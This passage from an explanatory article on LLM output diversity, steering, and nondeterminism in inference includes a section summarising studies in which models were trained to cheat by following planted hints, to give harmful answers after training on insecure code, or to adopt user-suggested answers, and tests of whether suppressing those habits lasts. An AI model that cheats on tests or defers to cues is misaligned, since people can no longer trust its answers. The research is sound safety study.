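where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness, p(y) is its probability under the model before post-training, and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. It was 0.57 with one model supplying the probabilities and 0.65 with another.

A common form of reinforcement learning raises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best new probabilities are proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y) / β). Inserting the formula for the reward gives

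p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y) / β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the power matters. Say three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.19, the power is 4:

| Joke | Before | To the fourth power | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.0081 | 0.11 |
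| Third | 0.20 | 0.0016 | 0.02 |

After training, the first joke, which was already the most common, appears nearly every time. Among equally good answers, training has an effect like lowering the sampling temperature, but the change is in the model's weights.

The estimate of α may be too high, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. Typicality bias in ratings also can't explain variety lost before training uses any ratings. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model's variety score for poems was 45.4 percent before post-training, 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.8 percent after preference training. About 70 percent of the loss therefore came before preference training.

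*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much diversity Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, lost at each stage. The table shows the change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the original level, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
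|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage and regained some variety when it trained on answers from more sources, so the choice of training examples seems to matter at least as much as the method. RL-Zero, which skipped the first two stages, kept nearly all its variety.

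Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether the loss of variety came from reasoning before answering. They prefilled an empty reasoning section so the Think version had to answer directly. Accuracy fell on many tasks, but variety hardly changed.

Some of this narrowing is useful. In story writing, Think and Instruct lost 63 percent of their variety, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97 percent of the time. Giving fewer bad answers also reduces variety, but on a test of instruction following, 83 percent of the loss remained among correct answers alone.

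### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, can recover some of the lost variety by asking for several answers with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". This works because the most typical reply to such a request is a list of different jokes, rather than the single most typical joke. For more variety, a user can ask only for answers with a probability below 0.10. The model writes these probabilities as text, so they are not the numbers that softmax computes.

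In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests. In the poem test, after preference training, it kept about 67 percent of the model's original variety, compared with 24 percent for ordinary requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

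| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list provided 93 percent of the improvement. For poems and stories, most of it came only with the probabilities.

Follow-up studies from 2026 also give mixed results. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for every answer to questions with many right answers, either with a probability for each answer (verbalized sampling) or without. In up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities without probabilities and 87.2 percent with them. Llama 8B covered 92.4 percent without them and 93.8 percent with them. The study concludes that verbalized sampling does about as well as simply asking for every answer, or worse.

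Asking a model for a distribution has a clearer advantage over repeatedly asking it for one answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had a model choose among 300 airports as travel destinations. Repeated requests for one choice produced very few different airports, even at temperature 1, while a single request for a distribution produced a much wider range. A wide range isn't necessarily accurate, so a company predicting where people fly would still have to check the result against real bookings.

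Asking for originality has less effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of classifiable answers. But an overall measure of the number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a model can't by itself restore its variety. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, since it tested only one such change, switching off reasoning. Verbalized sampling shows that a prompt can still elicit many of the less typical answers after post-training. But it recovers only part of the lost variety, and the next ordinary request will get the typical answer again.

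### Prompts compared with activation steering

If an instruction can't fully overcome a habit, a researcher with access to the model's internal vectors can try activation steering, which adds another vector to them as the model runs. Like a prompt, steering leaves the weights unchanged. To make a model more formal, for example, a researcher might subtract the average vector for casual answers from the average for formal ones and add the difference at one layer.

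*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting steered two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, better than methods that change the models' internal vectors directly. Fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal vectors into many separate features that researchers can turn up or down, were not competitive. Methods that use internal vectors did best at a different task, detecting whether a concept is present.

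Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose the features, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This narrows the gap but doesn't put steering ahead of prompting, which beat fine-tuning in AxBench.

AxBench mainly tests whether a method can add a concept to the output. Suppressing a trained habit is a different problem, and steering can have an advantage there. For example, it made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to follow its system prompt. But steering isn't necessarily more precise. When Hahm and colleagues steered their model towards the first behaviour of each character, the second, unrequested behaviour appeared in up to 60 to 90 percent of responses at some settings. It still appeared after they removed its direction from the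 steering vector.

### Does further training remove a habit?

Further training could remove a habit instead of masking it, but a habit that becomes rare in tests may still return under other conditions. Two studies from late 2026 looked for such returns.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used consistency training to reduce a model's tendency to adopt an answer the user suggests. This training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". They tried four versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each matching one of the following: the written answers, the internal vectors, the attention patterns, or how often the model gives the suggested answer. All four reduced the habit. On Gemma, two removed at least three quarters of it and the others about half.

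The models had learned to give the cue less weight, whether or not it was correct. On questions they got wrong without help, a correct suggestion lost about as much influence as an incorrect one. This follows from the training goal, since a model can always give consistent answers by ignoring the cue. Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that depended on whether the cue was correct, but these mostly weakened the whole effect.

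The improvement also depended on the cue's position. In training, the cue always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, the versions that match internal vectors and attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the habit.

Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the mechanism behind the habit remained after training. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that pass a cue on to the answer. The researchers reset these heads to the values they have without the cue. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent. Training had reduced the cue's effect, but the cue still influenced the answer through these heads.

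He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested whether a suppressed habit returns. They taught GPT-OSS 20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, tried to train the habit away, and then trained the model on other data. Their own method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning and starts some attempts partway through a cheating answer, so the model learns to recover after it has begun to go wrong. The table shows how often a hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one. Before suppression, the rate was 70.3 percent.

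| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The large increase in the last column is poor evidence that the old habit was still present, because a model without the habit can also learn to cheat from examples. The original model's rate rose from 26.1 to 70.3 percent after training on 2,000 examples, most of them of cheating, and the suppressed models ended up cheating much less than that. The middle column is more informative, because the rate roughly doubled with every method even though the unrelated examples had nothing to do with hints.

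PEARL did even better against a broader habit. After training on insecure code, the same model gave harmful answers to 29.5 percent of unrelated questions. All three methods in the table reduced this to below 4 percent. He and colleagues then trained the corrected models on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. The rate rose to 14.8 percent in the model corrected by supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 percent in the one corrected by ordinary reinforcement learning, but stayed below 2 percent in the one corrected by PEARL. In the smaller Qwen3 4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against training on 2,000 examples of cheating.

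Training can also remove a habit that nobody could have named in a prompt, but someone has to find the habit first. Hahm and colleagues reduced their characters' unrequested behaviours to 0 percent by training the model against behaviours they had already identified, before the fine-tuning that would have brought them out.

OpenAI stopped using the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, so that later models would be less likely to pick up the habit of mentioning them. It has not published counts of these words from a model trained this way.

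## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

Training makes some answers more likely than others, but it doesn't determine which one a user gets. The same prompt and weights can produce a different answer on the next run. Most of this variation comes from sampling, and the rest comes from how companies run their models.

### Nearly certain at every step

Suppose a prompt gives the top token a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps. The chance that sampling picks the top token every time is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If the remaining 0.01 always belongs to a single rival token, two runs have only about a 2 percent chance of being identical. A prompt that raised the top token's probability to 0.999 would increase the 13 percent to 82 percent, but the sampler would still pick each token using a pseudo-random number that the prompt doesn't affect.

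Many of the differences are harmless, such as "the refund" instead of "your refund". Differences matter more when the model is choosing an action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that may respond to the same message by asking a question, checking the customer's account or recommending escalation. Its first action determines what it reads next, so one token can change the rest of the case.

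*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) measures how often very short answers change. The researchers asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. The table shows the percentage of questions on a general knowledge test that got a consistent answer.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
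|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before post-training | 53 | 25 | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, after post-training | 79 | 62 | 50 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74 | 49 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 96 | 94 |

At a low temperature, a model can answer consistently even if it only moderately prefers one answer. If it splits 80 to 20 between two answers at temperature 1, it has a 38 percent chance of giving the same answer in at least nine of ten runs. At temperature 0.3, the split becomes 99 to 1 and the chance rises to 99.6 percent. Temperature affected the larger models much less, presumably because they already put most of their probability on one answer.

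As with rewording, this inconsistency hardly shows in a model's average score. The post-trained Llama 3 8B's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, even at temperature 1, where half of its answers were inconsistent.

At temperature 0.3, the same model was consistent but wrong on 22 percent of the questions. Its consistent answers were right 73 percent of the time at temperature 0.3 and 86 percent of the time at temperature 1. At the higher temperature, the model is consistent across ten draws only when one answer is much more probable than the others, so agreement there is better evidence that an answer is correct.

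### Asking for a random answer

Concentrated probabilities are a problem when a user wants the answers to vary. Suppose a model asked to flip a fair coin writes "heads" with probability 0.8 and "tails" otherwise. Over 100 separate conversations, it would give about 80 heads, while a fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads in about 96 percent of sets of 100 flips. The conversations have to be separate because a model that writes a list of flips can use the earlier results to balance the later ones.

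Changing the decoding doesn't solve this. Greedy decoding would give heads every time. Doubling the temperature would still leave heads twice as likely as tails. Only an infinite temperature would make them equal, and it would make every other token in the vocabulary just as likely too. A user can ask for equal chances, but the model then has to give the two tokens equal scores, which is a different task from describing a fair coin correctly.

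The model that kept naming the same few airports as travel destinations had this problem too. A developer who needs every option to have an equal chance can have an ordinary program choose at random and put the result in the prompt.

### Why temperature zero can still vary

A developer can take chance out of the choice of tokens by using greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, or by fixing the seed, the starting value from which a program calculates its pseudo-random numbers. With a fixed seed, every run uses the same numbers. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled run is then fully repeatable, provided that the weights, the prompt, the decoding and the arithmetic are also the same. Users of a hosted model can't control the arithmetic. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes repeating a response with a fixed seed as only "a best effort".

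The arithmetic can vary because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals.

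According to Thinking Machines Lab, the operations that generate text normally don't depend on which of a graphics chip's processors finishes first. When such a chip repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results are identical. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that the order changes because the processors finish in an unpredictable sequence.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server handles at once. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Each processor can add up whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some processors idle, so the program may split a sum between several of them and combine the parts. The same prompt can therefore have its numbers added in a different order on a busy server than on a quiet one. Someone who knows every request the server is handling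 may be able to predict its behavior perfectly, but a user knows only their own request.

Rounding usually affects only the last digits of a score, but that can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In the first example of a complaint summary, the instruction to stay neutral raised the score of "requesting" to 2, the same as "upset". If rounding then adds 0.001 to one of them, greedy decoding picks that word, and the rest of the summary continues from it.

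Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each response was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the responses kept diverging at later points where two next tokens were almost equally likely.

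The company then rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical.

### The cost in speed

Batch invariance makes generation slower because the server can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with the ordinary software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42 seconds, 61.5 percent longer than the ordinary software.

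SGLang, a program for running open models, has a faster deterministic mode than Thinking Machines Lab's. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent for its two fastest set-ups, with individual results from 24 to 46 percent. The two labs tested different workloads, so their averages aren't strictly comparable. In tests with 50 trials, SGLang's ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same input, while the deterministic mode always gave one. LMSYS still recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

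### Which tokens are most affected?

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at the probabilities rather than the finished text. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, repeating each prompt 50 times alongside different requests. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was almost the same for every model and chip, and they found no effect of size in a further test with models of 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger batches increased the variation.

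The scores themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern comes from softmax. For a small change Δz in one token's score, its probability p changes by approximately

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × Δz

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Raising the score by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.525 and one of 0.99 to 0.991. A prompt that makes the model more certain therefore reduces variation from both rounding and sampling.

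Fu and colleagues expect rounding to substantially affect text at temperatures above zero too. The effect is probably small next to that of sampling, so rounding matters most to people who have otherwise removed the randomness. If rounding moves a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.52, it changes the outcome of about one draw in 50, whereas two draws from a fifty-fifty split differ half the time.

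Under greedy decoding, even a large change in probability affects the output only if it reverses the order of the top two tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) counted these reversals in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters by comparing its top token at 32,640 steps when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19 percent. At all 62, the scores of the top two tokens had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3 percent of all steps.

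The number format also matters. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that stores fewer digits, 320 top tokens changed, while none changed with 32-bit numbers. The 32-bit format needs about twice the memory and computation.

A developer who tests only one text length could wrongly conclude that a model is perfectly repeatable. With texts of 384 tokens and a batch of eight, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps. With texts of 512 tokens, it changed nothing, because the software happened to add in the same order.

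### Saved calculations

Prefix caching is another source of variation. When several requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, a server can save its calculations for that opening and reuse them. This greatly reduces the computation agents need, since an agent sends its whole growing history at every step. But reusing saved results can change the order in which the server adds numbers in the remaining calculations.

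*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated the effect of caching by sending requests one at a time with greedy decoding, which ruled out batching and sampling as causes. The tests used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 80 tasks that required several rounds of tool use. With the cache off, repeated runs matched in every token and every recorded probability, in all ten combinations of software, model and number format. Turning the cache on changed the output in 36 to 91 percent of tasks, depending on the combination. Repeating a run with the cache on changed the output in 9 to 78 percent of tasks.

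When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs also gave identical output each time. The output therefore depended on both the request, which is all a user sends, and what the server had saved from earlier work.

The effect was larger when the model's weights were compressed. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of tasks in which the cache changed the output rose from 37.4 percent with 16-bit weights to 82.5 percent with 4-bit weights. Near-ties were hardly more common in the compressed versions, but the cache disturbed the scores more. Converting the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which barely changed their values, lowered the share to 33.4 percent. The increase therefore came mainly from the arithmetic used for compressed weights, not from the loss of detail in the weights. This result comes from one program, llama.cpp, and may not hold for others.

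A model can word a solution differently and still reach the same answer. On 500 school maths problems, the cache changed the wording of 45.4 percent of the 4-bit model's solutions, but only nine answers went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. The agent tasks were too hard for these models, so it is unclear whether the cache affected success on them.

### Training a model to avoid near-ties

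Instead of making the arithmetic repeatable, developers could train a model to have fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

penalty = max(0, m − gap)

Here, gap is the difference between the top two scores, and m is the smallest desired gap, set at twice the largest change that batching normally caused. With m at 1.5, the penalty is 1.1 for a gap of 0.4 and zero for a gap of 2. The penalty only rewards the model for scoring one token clearly above the rest, whether or not that token is correct.

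They fine-tuned the post-trained version of the small Qwen model on school maths problems, with and without the penalty. Batching changed the output for 53.8 percent of the problems without the penalty and 38.1 percent with it, and the number of changed tokens fell by 35 percent. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. The penalty did not help on programming problems, so it had made the model's predictions more decisive only for the kind of text used in training.

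Training made the remaining changes rarer, but a tie had to be just as close as before to cause one, because rounding on the chip was the same. More than a third of the outputs still varied, so the method is a poor substitute for batch invariance, though it adds nothing to the cost of running the model.

### What the company controls

A company can also change the model. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, warn that providers may put a new version behind an existing name without telling users. They cite OpenAI's warning that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI introduced a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each response to help developers track such changes.

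Without a code like this, a developer can check for changes by regularly running a fixed set of prompts, many times each. If a model called a complaint urgent in 80 of 100 runs last month and in 60 of 100 now, something has probably changed. A drop from 80 to 75 could easily be chance.

Companies have also removed some settings that developers used to limit variation. In 2025, Anthropic let developers set temperature or top-p for Claude Haiku 4.5, but no longer both. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error if a developer set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, according to the developer guide *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). The restrictions also apply to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

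Developers who get the error at least know that the setting doesn't work. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 succeed but these settings are ignored. A team could keep "temperature 0" in its software and wrongly believe that it still reduces variation.

Developers now have to rely on prompting to guide style, as the Opus 4.7 guide advises. Anthropic offers an effort setting with five levels, but it controls how deeply the model reasons, not how it draws tokens. In Anthropic's tests, lines such as "answer directly without deliberating" didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, so the company tells developers to remove them and lower the effort instead.

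The Opus 4.7 guide also repeats Anthropic's statement that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs. That is true, but a low temperature could still make them much more alike. In the 200-token example, with one rival token at each step, halving the temperature changes the top token's odds from 99:1 to 9,801:1. The chance of getting the greedy text then rises from 13 to 98 percent. A prompt would have to raise the top token's score by another 4.6 at every step to have the same effect.

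The loss is smaller for short answers from capable models. Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 94 percent of questions at temperature 1, only four percentage points less than at 0.3. Developers can also run a prompt several times and take a majority vote, though this costs more. Researchers can no longer study a model's single most likely output, and people who want more variety can't raise the temperature.

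### Is repeatable output desirable?

Joshi and colleagues argued in January 2026 that companies shouldn't aim for identical outputs by default. A language model produces a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. They propose aiming for a stable distribution or stable meaning instead. With a stable distribution, a model that labels a complaint urgent in 80 percent of runs today should do so in 80 percent of runs tomorrow. With stable meaning, summaries may differ in wording but should report the same information.

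The argument for testing a model with sampling is strongest for safety testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to some prompt in 1 percent of sampled runs. A test that uses greedy decoding will probably never show that reply, however often the tester repeats it. A test with 500 sampled runs would have a 99 percent chance of showing it at least once. If the company deploys the model with sampling, users will see a failure that the greedy test missed.

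However, this objection applies to judging a model by one greedy answer, not to making its arithmetic repeatable. LMSYS made sampling repeatable in SGLang too. SGLang uses the seed to generate a random-looking number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with its softmax probability. A tester can run a prompt with 500 seeds, get varied replies and reproduce any dangerous one exactly. Majority voting still works because each run can have its own seed.

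Joshi and colleagues also object that determinism makes an attack reliable once someone has found it. Randomness offers only weak protection, because an attacker can usually try again. An attack that works in 10 percent of runs has a 90 percent chance of working at least once in 22 attempts.

The main argument for reproducibility comes from science and engineering, where it is hard to tell whether a software change made a difference if an experiment or a bug can't be repeated. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example from reinforcement learning, where one program often generates a model's answers while another adjusts its weights. Because the two programs round numbers differently, the answers come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. In one experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training, but training ran smoothly when both programs produced identical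 numbers. A statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

Pinhanez and colleagues argue for consistency on legal grounds, writing that in many countries, giving different answers to customers who ask identical questions counts as deception or discrimination. Repeatable arithmetic would help only if the questions were identical. Two customers with the same broken kettle will almost never describe it in the same words, so consistency across different wordings matters more for them.
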